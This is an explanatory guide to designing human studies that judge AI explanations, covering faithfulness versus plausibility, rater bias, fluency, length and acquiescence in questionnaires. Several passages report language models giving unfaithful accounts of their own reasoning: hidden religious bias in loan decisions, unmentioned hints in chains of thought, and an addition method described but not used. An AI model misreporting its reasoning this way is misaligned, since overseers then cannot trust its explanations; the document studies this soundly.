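# How to design human studies that judge AI explanations

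## What does a human study of AI explanations measure?

An AI model turns an input into an output through millions or billions of numerical operations, too many for anyone to follow. The field of explainable AI, or interpretability, develops methods that describe those operations in terms a person can understand. Such a description is called an explanation. It may cover one output, such as why the model rejected a particular loan, or how some part of the model behaves in general. Both kinds of explanation need to be tested to find out whether they are any good.

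In a human study of AI explanations, researchers show explanations to people, called raters, who score them or use them to answer questions. Each question a rater answers is called an item. What the numbers measure depends heavily on the items. If researchers ask raters whether an explanation is good, the study may mostly measure how good it looks.

### Three kinds of explanation

For a model that sorts texts into categories, an explanation can mark the words that mattered most. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a method for finding those words. LIME removes words from the text at random, records the model's output for each cut version, and fits a weighted sum to the results, counting versions closer to the original more heavily. The words with the largest weights become the explanation. In one example, the model sorted newsgroup posts into "Atheism"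 and "Christianity", and LIME highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, so the model had learned a coincidence in the training data.

Some explanations are reasons that a language model writes in prose. In an example from *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a model is asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. It will typically write that the third side is the square root of 25 + 144, which is 13 cm, and that the three sides add up to 30 cm. Researchers call such text a chain of thought when it comes before the final answer.

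Some explanations are labels for a unit, which is a single neuron, channel or learned feature inside a model. A unit's activation is a number for each input. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) describes the usual way to label a unit, which is to collect the texts with the highest activation and have a language model summarise what they share. In the paper's example, texts about childhood memories, appreciation for science and a rewarding career get the label "Personal experiences or opinions". Bills et al. (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used this approach to label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older language model.

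### Accuracy and plausibility

An explanation's accuracy, which most of the literature calls faithfulness, is how well it matches what the model does. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a person, whether or not it is accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complained that researchers often conflated the two. The distinction is now common enough that Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent AI*, use it to organise their survey of explanations for language models.

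A loan decision shows how the two can differ. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave the language model Claude Sonnet 4 pairs of loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. In one pair, the model rejected one application and approved the other, without mentioning religion in either explanation. It described the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem when it rejected the first application, but wrote that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio when it approved the second.

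A loan officer who read either reason alone would find nothing odd in it. One flipped decision could be a fluke, but across all 2,500 applications, applicants with a minority religion were approved 3.7 percentage points more often, a difference nobody could spot by reading reasons one at a time. Where the decision flipped, only 12.4% of the responses cited religion as a factor.

When researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of adding digit by digit with a carry. Barez and colleagues recount that tracing the model's internal computation had also revealed features that worked like a lookup table, roughly "a number near 36 plus a number near 60", which the explanation left out. A rater would probably still approve of the explanation, since it describes how most people do the sum.

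Omissions like this seem to be common. In a test that Anthropic published in April 2025, researchers slipped hints about the answer into quiz questions and looked at the cases where the model had used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of them and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Researchers disagree about whether every such omission makes an explanation inaccurate. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that an explanation can be accurate without naming the hint, and gives examples in which the hint changes the reasoning itself. In one, a model was asked whether a coin can be transported along a sea of mercury. It first wrote that the mercury would resist the coin's movement, and answered no. After a hint attributed to a professor, it wrote that the flowing mercury would carry the coin along, and answered yes. The second explanation may well describe the steps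 that led to the new answer, but it doesn't show why the answer changed. A study of accuracy therefore has to state whether an explanation should capture the steps that led to the answer or what caused the answer to change. Otherwise, raters and researchers will be checking different things.

An explanation can also be accurate and look wrong. The classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re" to label a post atheist, though they are no reason to call it that. A rater who marks down LIME's explanation because the highlighted words make no sense penalises LIME for correctly showing what the classifier used. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, relays the more general point that inspecting an unreasonable-looking explanation can't show whether the model or the explanation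 method is at fault.

Ribeiro and colleagues checked LIME's accuracy without raters. They trained classifiers simple enough to read directly, each using at most ten words for any one text, and LIME recovered more than 90% of those words. This kind of check works only when the researcher already knows what the model uses, which is rarely true for a large language model.

### Validity and reliability

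Measurement theory has a simple way to describe what goes wrong when raters reward plausibility in a study of accuracy. Any one score is a sum of three parts:

score = true value + systematic error + random error

The true value is the quantity the study is meant to measure, here the accuracy of the explanation. Accuracy is a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation is always an approximation, so almost none would count as strictly accurate. Systematic error shifts all raters' scores in the same direction. Random error differs from rater to rater and averages out to zero.

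Suppose an explanation deserves a 3 on a scale from 1 to 7, but reads so smoothly that raters give it a 5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 between raters. If *n* raters judge independently, the random error in their average has a standard deviation of 1.5/√*n*, while the systematic error stays at 2. The typical total error (the root mean square) is √(2² + 1.5²/*n*).

| Raters | Average score to expect | Random error of the average | Typical total error |
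|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1.5 | 2.50 |
| 9 | 5 | 0.5 | 2.06 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.15 | 2.01 |

With 100 raters, the study would report about 5.0, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4.7 to 5.3. The interval is narrow, but the true value of 3 is far outside it.

When a study compares two explanations, the error cancels if both receive the same 2-point bonus. But if the second explanation deserves a 4 and gets no bonus because it reads clumsily, the study will tend to rank the worse explanation first, 5 against 4. With 10 raters per explanation, the random error of that difference is about 0.67, and a cautious researcher would call the result inconclusive. With 100 raters each, it falls to 0.21, and the wrong ranking becomes highly statistically significant.

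Reliability is the degree to which a score would stay the same with other raters, items or occasions. Validity is the degree to which the score reflects what it is meant to measure. Adding raters improves reliability, but it does not improve validity if the raters share the same error. For the same reason, raters can agree closely and still be wrong. Two likely sources of shared error are fluency, the ease with which a text is read and understood, and acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. Removing either one requires a different question or a different study design.

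### What raters do

Most human studies of explanations give raters one of four tasks, which differ in whether the researcher can check the raters' answers against the model.

| Task | Typical item | What the answer can be checked against |
|---|---|---|
| Score an explanation | How good is this explanation, from 1 to 7? | Nothing |
| Choose between explanations | Which of these two is better? | Nothing, unless the researcher already knows which is more accurate |
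| Predict the model's output | Given this explanation and this input, what will the model answer? | The model's actual output |
| Identify what activates a unit | Given this label, which of these texts activates the unit? | The unit's recorded activations |

Jacovi and Goldberg object to having people score explanations. They argue that people can judge only whether an explanation is plausible, not whether it is accurate, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge accuracy would not need the explanation. The same argument applies to choosing the better of two explanations. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) lists this choice among its proposed experiments and describes it as a quantitative test of face validity, meaning whether something looks right on its surface.

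The argument doesn't apply to prediction tasks, because the rater no longer judges the explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim propose two versions. In forward simulation, the rater sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the rater also sees the output and says what change to the input would produce a different one. The researcher can then test the answer by running the model on the changed input. Researchers call success at these tasks simulatability. Jacovi and Goldberg object to human judgement, but they include forward simulation among the ways to map an explanation onto decisions that researchers can compare with the model's.

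They are much warier of studies that measure how well people do their own job with the help of an explanation, and they give a hypothetical example. A system highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the sensible-looking highlights, ignore the silly ones, and make better decisions, but the highlighted text played no special part in any of the model's answers. The users' decisions are scored against facts about the world, so the score reflects the correlation between how plausible the highlights look and whether the model is correct. A study of whether explanations are accurate needs to ask questions whose right answers are facts about the model.

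An answer key is easy to obtain for unit labels, because anyone with access to the model can record its activations. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) treats each label as a prediction about which inputs will activate the neuron. Among the GPT-2 XL labels that GPT-4 itself had scored in the top 0.6%, precision was only 0.64, so about a third of the inputs that fitted the label failed to activate the neuron. Human studies of labels don't always check them against activations. The survey by Feldhus and Kopf lists some that asked people about correctness, and others that asked about readability, plausibility or which label they preferred.

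### How the practice developed

Chang and colleagues used a task with a checkable answer in 2009, well before the present wave of work. They tested topic models, which sort the words in a document collection into themes, by asking people to find an item that researchers had planted among the model's real output. Doshi-Velez and Kim count this intrusion test as a form of forward simulation.

The 2016 LIME paper brought human experiments to explanations of single predictions. Ribeiro and colleagues showed crowd workers, 100 per condition, highlighted words from two versions of the religion classifier and asked which version would work better in the real world. The first had scored 94.0% on the original newsgroup test posts but only 57.3% on fresh web pages. The second, trained on cleaned data, had scored 88.6% and 69.0%. Workers were good at picking the second, whether LIME or a cruder method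 chose the highlighted words. The question had a right answer, but it was about the classifiers, so the experiment tested whether the explanations were useful more than whether they were accurate.

In a smaller experiment, 27 graduate students saw a deliberately bad image classifier that labeled an animal a wolf whenever there was snow in the picture. Before seeing explanations, 10 trusted it and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The students answered the same questions about the same pictures both times, and there was no comparison group, so some of the change may have come from looking a second time.

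Doshi-Velez and Kim wrote a year later that evaluation still relied on "you'll know it when you see it". They sorted the alternatives into three levels. Application-grounded evaluation has experts do the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses. Human-grounded evaluation uses simplified tasks that lay people can do. Functionally-grounded evaluation replaces people with a computable proxy for explanation quality, such as how few input features an explanation mentions. They thought this last level was most appropriate once human experiments had validated the type of model.

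Few researchers tested their explanations with people. Nauta and colleagues examined 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method, and found that one in five evaluated it with users, while one in three offered only anecdotal examples. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) reports a far lower share, 128 of 18,254 papers, or 0.7%. That is almost certainly an undercount, because the researchers looked for human studies only in papers whose title or abstract contained phrases such as "user evaluation".

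The most recent count is probably the better guide for machine learning. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) covered 617 explainability papers from three leading conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, in 2023 and 2024. User studies appeared in 11% of the papers, while authors claimed to test accuracy in 56%. A language model read the papers, and its answers matched the researchers' own in 22 of 25 spot checks. The survey left out human-computer interaction conferences, where user studies are more common.

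Critics cited by Nauta and colleagues argue that user studies favour simple explanations close to what people already expect, at the expense of methods that reflect the model better. Suh and colleagues in effect reply that an explanation is a signal, and that nobody can call it explanatory without confirming that people received and understood it. Both points can be true, but the critics' point is strongest where raters judge quality directly, as they did in many of the human studies that Suh and colleagues found. Some of these studies asked "Do you think this is explainable – yes or no?" Others had people choose between the new method and a baseline that contained grammatical errors or logical flaws. A fluent explanation could pass either test even if it was false of the model.

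## Do people give accurate explanations higher ratings?

To test whether people rate accurate explanations higher, researchers need explanations they can check against outside facts. Such facts are scarce for AI models, so some of the best evidence comes from people who forecast world events and write down their reasons. Once the outcome is known, researchers can compare it with how readers judged the reasoning.

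### Forecasts with known outcomes

*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed a geopolitical forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. Forecasters gave the probability of an event and could add a written reason. In the final season, the organisers asked other forecasters, who had already forecast the same questions, to rate the usefulness of some of these reasons from 1 to 5. The raters did not see the probability that went with each reason. The analysis covers 5,190 reasons with at least three ratings each.

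A forecast's Brier score is the squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Karvetski and colleagues compared each forecast with the median of the 11 forecasts before it:

advantage over the crowd = (crowd forecast − outcome)² − (own forecast − outcome)²

If the event happens, a forecaster who said 80% scores 0.04 and a crowd that said 60% scores 0.16, so the forecaster beats the crowd by 0.12. Comparing forecasters with the crowd stops them from earning credit for easy questions.

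The average rating correlated only .07 with this advantage, so ratings accounted for about half a percent of its variation. Ratings correlated far more strongly with length. The square root of a reason's word count correlated .62 with its rating, but −.03 with forecast accuracy in the same sample.

Luck explains some of the weakness. A careful forecaster who says 80% should still be wrong one time in five, and nothing in the tournament data predicted the accuracy of single forecasts well. But the raters also missed information in the text. An automated score, for which a language model looked for sixty reasoning patterns in each reason, reached .23 on the same forecasts, though it had an unfair advantage because Karvetski and colleagues had fitted it to the outcomes of earlier seasons. For example, extreme confidence was the strongest sign of a poor forecast, but it barely lowered the raters'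 ratings.

Averaging over many forecasts by the same person removes much of the luck, and ratings then seem to track accuracy more closely. They also tracked accuracy more closely in a second dataset, from a later experiment in which participants rated how helpful a reason was for revising their own forecast.

| Dataset | What the researchers scored | Correlation with human ratings | Correlation with automated score |
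|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament | 5,190 single forecasts | .07 | .23 |
| Tournament | 141 forecasters | .40 | .50 |
| Later experiment | 42,809 single forecasts | .19 | .16 |
| Later experiment | 2,221 forecasters | .33 | .46 |

So readers can partly tell who forecasts well, and they did slightly better than the automated score on single forecasts in the later experiment. Their ratings still correlated .53 with length.

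People wrote all these explanations, which limits what they can show about AI. The outcomes show whether a forecast was good, but not whether the written reason describes how the forecaster arrived at it. Karvetski and colleagues warn that some reasons may be justifications after the fact. The data therefore show only how well a convincing explanation predicts a correct conclusion. That link may well be weaker for AI models. A forecaster who thinks carefully about a question probably both forecasts better and writes a better reason, whereas a language model writes smooth prose whether or not it is right.

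### Preference, trust and performance

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, tested whether people do better with the explanations they prefer. They showed crowd workers 24 pictures of plates of food and asked whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. A simulated AI recommended an answer and was right three times out of four. For half the pictures, the explanation showed four plates the AI had supposedly classed as similar. For the other half, it listed the ingredients the AI had supposedly recognised.

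Of the 65 people who saw explanations, 63% preferred the AI with the ingredient lists. They also trusted it more (3.68 against 3.44 on a five-point scale). But when the AI was wrong, they answered correctly 48% of the time with ingredient lists and 63% with example plates. When the AI was right, the two kinds of explanation worked about equally well, and the overall difference was not significant. Each person saw only about three errors with each kind of explanation, so the result is based on few answers, but the team repeated the experiment and got the same main results.

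In a different task with nearly the same material, another 183 people learned the true fat content and had to predict the AI's decision. Unlike the other group, most of them (62%) preferred the example plates, although both kinds of explanation led to correct predictions 64% of the time. Preference depended on the task and did not match performance in either one.

Buçinca and colleagues take this as a warning against prediction tasks too, because they may misrepresent how people will decide in practice. The warning matters to a researcher who wants to know whether an explanation helps a dietitian, but it matters less for accuracy, which decisions about food don't test. The experiment also couldn't have compared accurate explanations with inaccurate ones, because the researchers had made up the AI.

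An experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani, which Buçinca and colleagues describe, comes closer to that comparison. People saw either misleading explanations of a biased model or truthful ones that revealed its bias. Those who saw the misleading explanations trusted the model almost ten times more. The experiment measured trust in the model, not ratings of the explanations, but a researcher who judged explanations by trust would have picked the misleading ones. Hase and Bansal (2020) collected ratings of explanation quality and found that they did not predict how much an explanation helped people anticipate a model's output.

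### Ease of reading

If ratings don't follow accuracy closely, they may follow fluency instead. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed people simple claims about where cities are and varied only how clearly the colour of the text stood out from the background. People were more likely to call the claims true when they were easy to read.

The food experiment provides tentative evidence of a similar effect for explanations of AI. In the prediction task, people found the example plates less mentally demanding than the ingredient lists (2.79 against 2.94 on a five-point scale) and trusted the AI slightly more when they saw them (3.55 against 3.40), though they predicted its decisions no better. But when people made their own decisions, they trusted the ingredient lists more. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people who are free to skim may take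 a demanding explanation as a sign of a competent AI. Fluency therefore probably distorts ratings, but researchers can't safely assume in which direction.

### Length

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) varied the length of AI explanations in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They had three language models answer multiple-choice or trivia questions, and asked 179 people to estimate the probability that each answer was correct. Some people saw a long explanation, with a median of 64 to 115 words depending on the model. Others saw a short one of 24 to 34 words, or about nine words with only the answer and how sure the model was.

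Longer explanations made people more confident that the answer was right. To test whether they also made people better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, the researchers took every pair of one correct and one incorrect answer and counted how often people had given the correct one the higher probability. Guessing would score .50. People scored .54 with long explanations and .57 with only a statement of certainty and no further explanation. The data were about four times more likely if length made no difference to this ability than if it did. The models' own internal probabilities scored between .75 and .78 on the same kind of test.

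Most participants lacked the expertise to check the answers, so they had to rely mostly on the text. Raters of AI explanations are usually in the same position, because they can't look inside the model. Other changes of style may matter less. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports no evidence that the kind of explanation substantially changed how well people's confidence matched their success.

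### Irrelevant detail and empty reasons

A series of psychology experiments that began in 2008 tested the effect of adding irrelevant science to an explanation. One item was about people's tendency to overestimate how many others know a fact that they know themselves. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view. The bad one restated the finding by saying that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know. For some readers, the good or bad explanation also mentioned that brain scans pointed to circuits in the frontal lobe, which explained nothing further.

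The neuroscience remark led novices and neuroscience students, though not experts, to rate the bad explanations higher. But the explanations with neuroscience were also longer, so Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins varied length, neuroscience and quality separately in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (2015). Students and crowd workers rated how satisfying each explanation was, from −3 to +3.

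| Difference between explanations | Lower average | Higher average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restatement or real explanation | −0.13 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Without or with irrelevant neuroscience | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Short or long | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.22 |

Mentioning neuroscience and adding length had independent effects on ratings. If these effects add up, a long restatement that mentions the brain closes more than half of the ratings gap between a short restatement and a short, correct explanation, both without neuroscience. Mentioning brain scans in general terms worked as well as naming scanning techniques and brain regions, so the effect did not depend on technical vocabulary.

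Weisberg and colleagues also asked people to choose the more satisfying of two explanations or call them equal. People picked the real explanation over the restatement 63.5% of the time when neither mentioned the brain, 72.0% when both did, and 51.7% when only the restatement did.

Scurich and Shniderman (2014) wrote in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations* that attempts to replicate the early findings on neuroscience text and brain images had mostly failed. The evidence for text has since improved. *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) cites a meta-analysis of 60 experiments with 13,800 participants that found a mild but clear effect among lay people. In the paper's own online study of 430 people, irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings mostly among those with less expertise.

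Their classroom data showed the opposite. From 2008 to 2022, 887 biology and biochemistry students each rated one explanation from −2 to +2. The good explanation averaged 0.83 on its own and 0.28 with the irrelevant remark. All these students read about the same phenomenon. In the online study, which used 18 phenomena, ratings differed about as much between phenomena as between good and bad explanations. Researchers who use only a few items can therefore mistake a quirk of their material for a general result.

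Readers in the online study gave the restatements an average rating of 0.20 on a scale from −3 to +3, above neutral, although the restatements explained nothing. Real explanations averaged only 0.89. Even some experts with years in academia rated a restatement 2 or 3.

*The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) showed that an empty reason can work almost as well as a real one. Experimenters asked people at a photocopier to let them go first. For a small request, people agreed nearly as often when the experimenter claimed to need to make copies as when the experimenter claimed to be in a rush, even though everyone at a photocopier needs to make copies. For a larger request, the empty reason stopped working, which suggests that people examine a reason more closely when more is at stake.

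*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband et al., 2019) found that users of a nutrition recommender reported similar trust whether its explanations were real or empty. With 30 people spread over three groups, the study could easily have missed a difference, so it is weak evidence that real and empty explanations produce equal trust. Researchers can include some empty explanations among the items as a precaution. If raters score them nearly as highly as the real ones, the ratings provide little information about content.

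### Prior belief

People also judge an argument by whether they believe its conclusion. If all birds are animals and no animals can fly, then no birds can fly. This argument is valid, but people reject it more often than the same argument about cats, because they know that birds can fly. *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (González, Rogers and Søgaard, 2021) examines how this bias affects studies of AI explanations.

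The study used models that answer questions about a short passage. Crowd workers saw the ten words that supposedly mattered most to each of two models and judged which model would perform better in practice. Two methods selected these words. The gradient method measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in each word, while integrated gradients adds up these responses along a path from a neutral input to the real one.

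One pair consisted of a good model and an absurd one, which the researchers had trained to answer with the first occurrence of the question's last word. People picked the good model 89% of the time with gradients and 95% with integrated gradients, so both methods appeared to work. The researchers then replaced the absurd model with a mediocre one whose highlights looked roughly sensible. People still picked the good model 85% of the time with gradients, but only 52% of the time with integrated gradients, which is about chance.

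The comments help explain the drop. When people compared the good and mediocre models using integrated gradients, they called the highlighted words irrelevant in half of their comments, compared with about 15% with gradients. González and colleagues leave open whether integrated gradients was the more accurate method. If it was, people were complaining about accurate highlights, as a rater might complain about LIME's "Posting" and "Host".

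In a separate experiment, people tried to predict the absurd model's answers without any explanation, and saw its actual answer after each question. They still gave the true answer 48% of the time and the model's answer only 16% of the time. With gradient highlights, they matched the model 69% of the time. Explanations can therefore overcome strong prior beliefs, but a study will detect this only if the model sometimes does things that people don't expect. When a model behaves sensibly, people can predict it from their own knowledge, and researchers wrongly attribute their accuracy to the explanation.

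People's wishes can have a similar effect to their expectations. Scurich and Shniderman had people read a news article about a neuroscience study. Readers judged the study sound when its result agreed with their existing views and criticised the same study when it didn't.

### Highlighted words

When an explanation highlights words in a text, raters can misread the highlights before they form any opinion of the explanation. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowd workers 150 sentences from reviews, with words shaded in lighter or darker red. Darker shading meant the word had mattered more to a model that judged whether the review was positive. The researchers then picked a word and asked how important it had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7.

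The shading was random, so people had no other information about what the model used, and their answers should have depended on colour alone. Colour did dominate, with a test statistic of 729 against about 4 for word length in the researchers' statistical model of the 7,500 answers. But ratings also depended on several things that should have had no influence. They rose with word length up to about eight letters, probably because a longer word covers a larger coloured area, and then fell. They were also lower in long sentences and rose gradually during the session.

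People also rated strongly positive or negative words as more important to the model. They seem to have partly judged how important each word would be to them, which is an easier question. One participant gave a full stop a 3 despite its red shading, because they couldn't see why a full stop would matter.

Word length also had an effect in a German study with a fact-checking task and in a study that replaced the random shading with real integrated gradients. Some other influences appeared in only some of the three studies. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) shows that the words on either side also have an influence. Schuff and colleagues found that replacing the shading with a bar chart removed the effect of word length. This change is easy to make, but it doesn't address people's own opinions about which words should count.

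### The illusion of understanding

Some studies ask raters how well they understand the model instead of how good the explanation is. But people can overestimate their own understanding, as Rozenblit and Keil (2002) found in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*. They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, and then to write out, step by step, how each device works. People lowered their ratings after trying to do this, because they had initially mistaken familiarity with the device for knowledge of its mechanism.

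*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik et al., 2021) found something similar with AI explanations. The participants, 40 in a supervised study and 107 crowd workers, had no technical background. They formed a view of how the model behaved in general from explanations of single predictions, and became less confident in that view once the researchers examined it.

Ratings of understanding can also miss differences between explanations. In the food experiment, people reported understanding the AI equally well with example plates and with ingredient lists, even though they caught far more of its errors with the plates. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people who checked claims using retrieved text or AI explanations reported average confidence above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, even when their judgments were wrong. It is better to ask people to use their understanding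 before they rate it, for instance by predicting a few outputs.

### Is plausibility a goal in its own right?

A researcher could accept all this and still argue that plausibility is worth measuring, because an explanation is useful only if someone reads it, understands it and takes it seriously. An accurate list of ten thousand numerical weights would help no one. On this view, low ratings indicate a defect even when the explanation accurately describes the model.

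Buçinca and colleagues say that trust and preference are valuable measures because they may predict whether people will pay attention to an AI's explanations. They want these measures to supplement measures of performance. A company designing a help page, or a teacher choosing between two explanations already known to be accurate, has good reason to ask people which one they prefer.

The reply fails when nobody has checked accuracy separately. Plausibility makes people more willing to act on an explanation, which is helpful only if the explanation is true and can be harmful otherwise. For example, people trusted the biased model more after seeing misleading explanations. If developers choose between explanation methods by their ratings, the evidence on length and irrelevant detail suggests they will often reward padding.

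Explanations are more useful when the more convincing ones accompany answers that are more likely to be right. Steyvers and colleagues wrote explanations that opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and people's confidence rose and fell with the wording. When the researchers kept only the responses in which the wording matched the model's internal probability, people were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and their confidence was closer to the models' real success rate. However, people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, perhaps because someone who doubts the model but doesn't know the subject has no better answer to give.

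## How does the tendency to agree distort questionnaires?

Questionnaires about AI explanations usually consist of statements such as "this explanation shows why the model made its decision", which raters mark on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". If every statement praises the explanation, acquiescence (the tendency to agree whatever a statement says) raises the explanation's score. Researchers then can't tell from the answers whether a rater admires the explanation or agrees with everything.

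### Why people agree

More than a hundred studies have found acquiescence, the tendency to agree, according to *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options* (Saris, Revilla and colleagues, 2010). The paper describes three explanations, each with some evidence. One is that some people are polite by temperament and agree to avoid friction. Another is that some people assume the researcher believes the statement, and defer because they see the researcher as more expert or of higher status. The third is that people testing a claim tend to look for reasons it might be true, and some save effort by agreeing before they look for reasons against it.

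All three could easily apply to a study of explanations. A crowd worker has good reason to hurry, and someone who has never trained a model may assume that the researchers wouldn't show a bad explanation. Saris and colleagues also suggest that acquiescence may occur mainly among people who have no opinion. Raters who can't look inside a model often have little to base an opinion on.

Acquiescence can also distort comparisons between explanations. Raters who can't follow a technical explanation may agree more readily than raters who can follow a simple one, which inflates the technical explanation's ratings more.

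### Reversed statements

The traditional remedy is a balanced questionnaire, in which half the statements favour the explanation and half go against it. Suppose a rater answers 4 on a five-point agreement scale to both "this explanation shows why the model made its decision" and "this explanation does not show why the model made its decision". On the first statement alone, the explanation scores a favourable 4. To include the second, the researcher reverses the answer by subtracting it from 6, which gives 2. The two scores average 3, the neutral midpoint.

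In general, let *t* be the answer that reflects the rater's opinion and *a* the amount that acquiescence adds:

answer to the favourable statement = *t* + *a*

answer to the opposite statement = (6 − *t*) + *a*

opposite statement after reversal = *t* − *a*

average = *t*

Researchers can also use the two answers to calculate acquiescence, which is half their sum minus 3. In the example, that is 8/2 − 3 = 1 point. A truly neutral rater would have answered 3 and 3, which gives the same average of 3 after reverse-scoring, so researchers should keep the separate answers to distinguish the two cases.

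The cancellation is exact only if acquiescence affects both statements equally and the scale leaves room for it. On a five-point scale, a rater whose opinion is a 5 can't answer 6. With one point of acquiescence, this rater answers 5 to the original statement and 2 to the reversed one. The 2 is reverse-scored as a 4, so the average is 4.5 instead of 5.

Reversed statements also cause problems. A rater who thinks an explanation deserves a 5 but overlooks the word "not" answers 5 to both statements, which average to 3 after the reversed one is rescored. If one rater in ten makes this mistake, the expected gap between an explanation that deserves a 5 and one that deserves a 3 shrinks from 2 points to 1.8. In *Development and validation of the TechTra Scales*, Hein, Ullrich and Diefenbach (2026) left reversed statements out of a questionnaire about how transparent people find a technology, arguing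 that they make a questionnaire harder to use and may add variation unrelated to its subject.

Reversed statements can also make one attitude look like two. Researchers check what a questionnaire measures with factor analysis, which identifies groups of statements whose answers rise and fall together. Each group counts as a factor, so a questionnaire about one attitude should produce one factor. Suppose people differ in how much they trust an AI and in how readily they agree with statements (acquiescence). Their answers to trust statements then depend on trust plus acquiescence, and their answers to distrust statements depend on acquiescence minus trust. If the variance of acquiescence is a quarter of the variance of trust, the correlation between the two sets of answers is (0.25 − 1)/(0.25 + 1) = −.6. Without acquiescence, it would be −1. A researcher who sees −.6 might wrongly conclude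 that trust and distrust are separate attitudes.

### Are trust and distrust two things?

This ambiguity affects the trust questionnaire that AI researchers use most often. Jian, Bisantz and Drury published it in 2000 for automated systems in general. It has seven statements of trust and five of distrust, such as "The AI is dependable" and "The AI is deceptive" in the version adapted for AI. Some researchers reverse the scores on the five distrust statements and average all twelve, while others report separate scores for trust and distrust.

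*To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 1,485 people in the United States. Each person watched one video of an AI that behaved well and another of an AI that behaved badly, such as a self-driving car that seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian, or a chatbot that claimed 50 was bigger than 5,000. A single factor fitted the answers poorly. Two factors fitted better, though one of the three main measures of fit still missed its target. The paper therefore recommends scoring trust and distrust separately, without reversing any answers.

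They argue that someone may trust a chatbot to write poems but distrust it to find scientific references, and that a single average would hide both attitudes. But they concede that mixing positive and negative wording could have produced the second factor, as it has in questionnaires about usability and website aesthetics.

The average scores show no sign of general acquiescence. If trust and distrust were exact opposites, their scores on this seven-point scale would add up to 8 without acquiescence and to more with it. For the well-behaved chatbot, trust averaged 4.57 and distrust 2.31, which add up to 6.88. The sums for the other three videos lie between 6.8 and 7.0. The sums may fall below 8 because the answers ran from "not at all" to "extremely", so a 4 already expressed a fair amount of trust or distrust. Individuals may still have differed in how freely they chose high numbers, which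 is enough to create a second factor.

Researchers who report only the combined average of the trust and distrust scores risk mixing two attitudes. If they report only the trust score, it still includes any acquiescence that the distrust statements would have cancelled. Publishing both scores is safest, and anyone can calculate the average from them.

An earlier version of the study, *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024), also covers a newer trust scale by Hoffman and colleagues. Seven of its eight statements are positive and one is negative ("I am wary of the AI"). A single factor fitted this scale well by most measures. But one negative statement can hardly form a separate factor, so the good fit doesn't rule out a tendency to agree.

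### Asking about the thing itself

Researchers can also avoid agree/disagree statements. Instead of asking people whether they agree that their health is excellent, researchers can ask how good their health is, with answers from "excellent" to "very bad". Saris and colleagues call such questions item-specific, because the answer options describe the thing being asked about.

Item-specific questions also remove ambiguity about what disagreement means. People who disagree that they are "generally happy" may be unhappy, or they may be happy all the time and find "generally" too weak. Similarly, a rater could reject the statement "this explanation is fairly complete" because the explanation is fully complete or because it leaves out nearly everything. "Strongly disagree" is also ambiguous, since it can express an extreme position or just great certainty.

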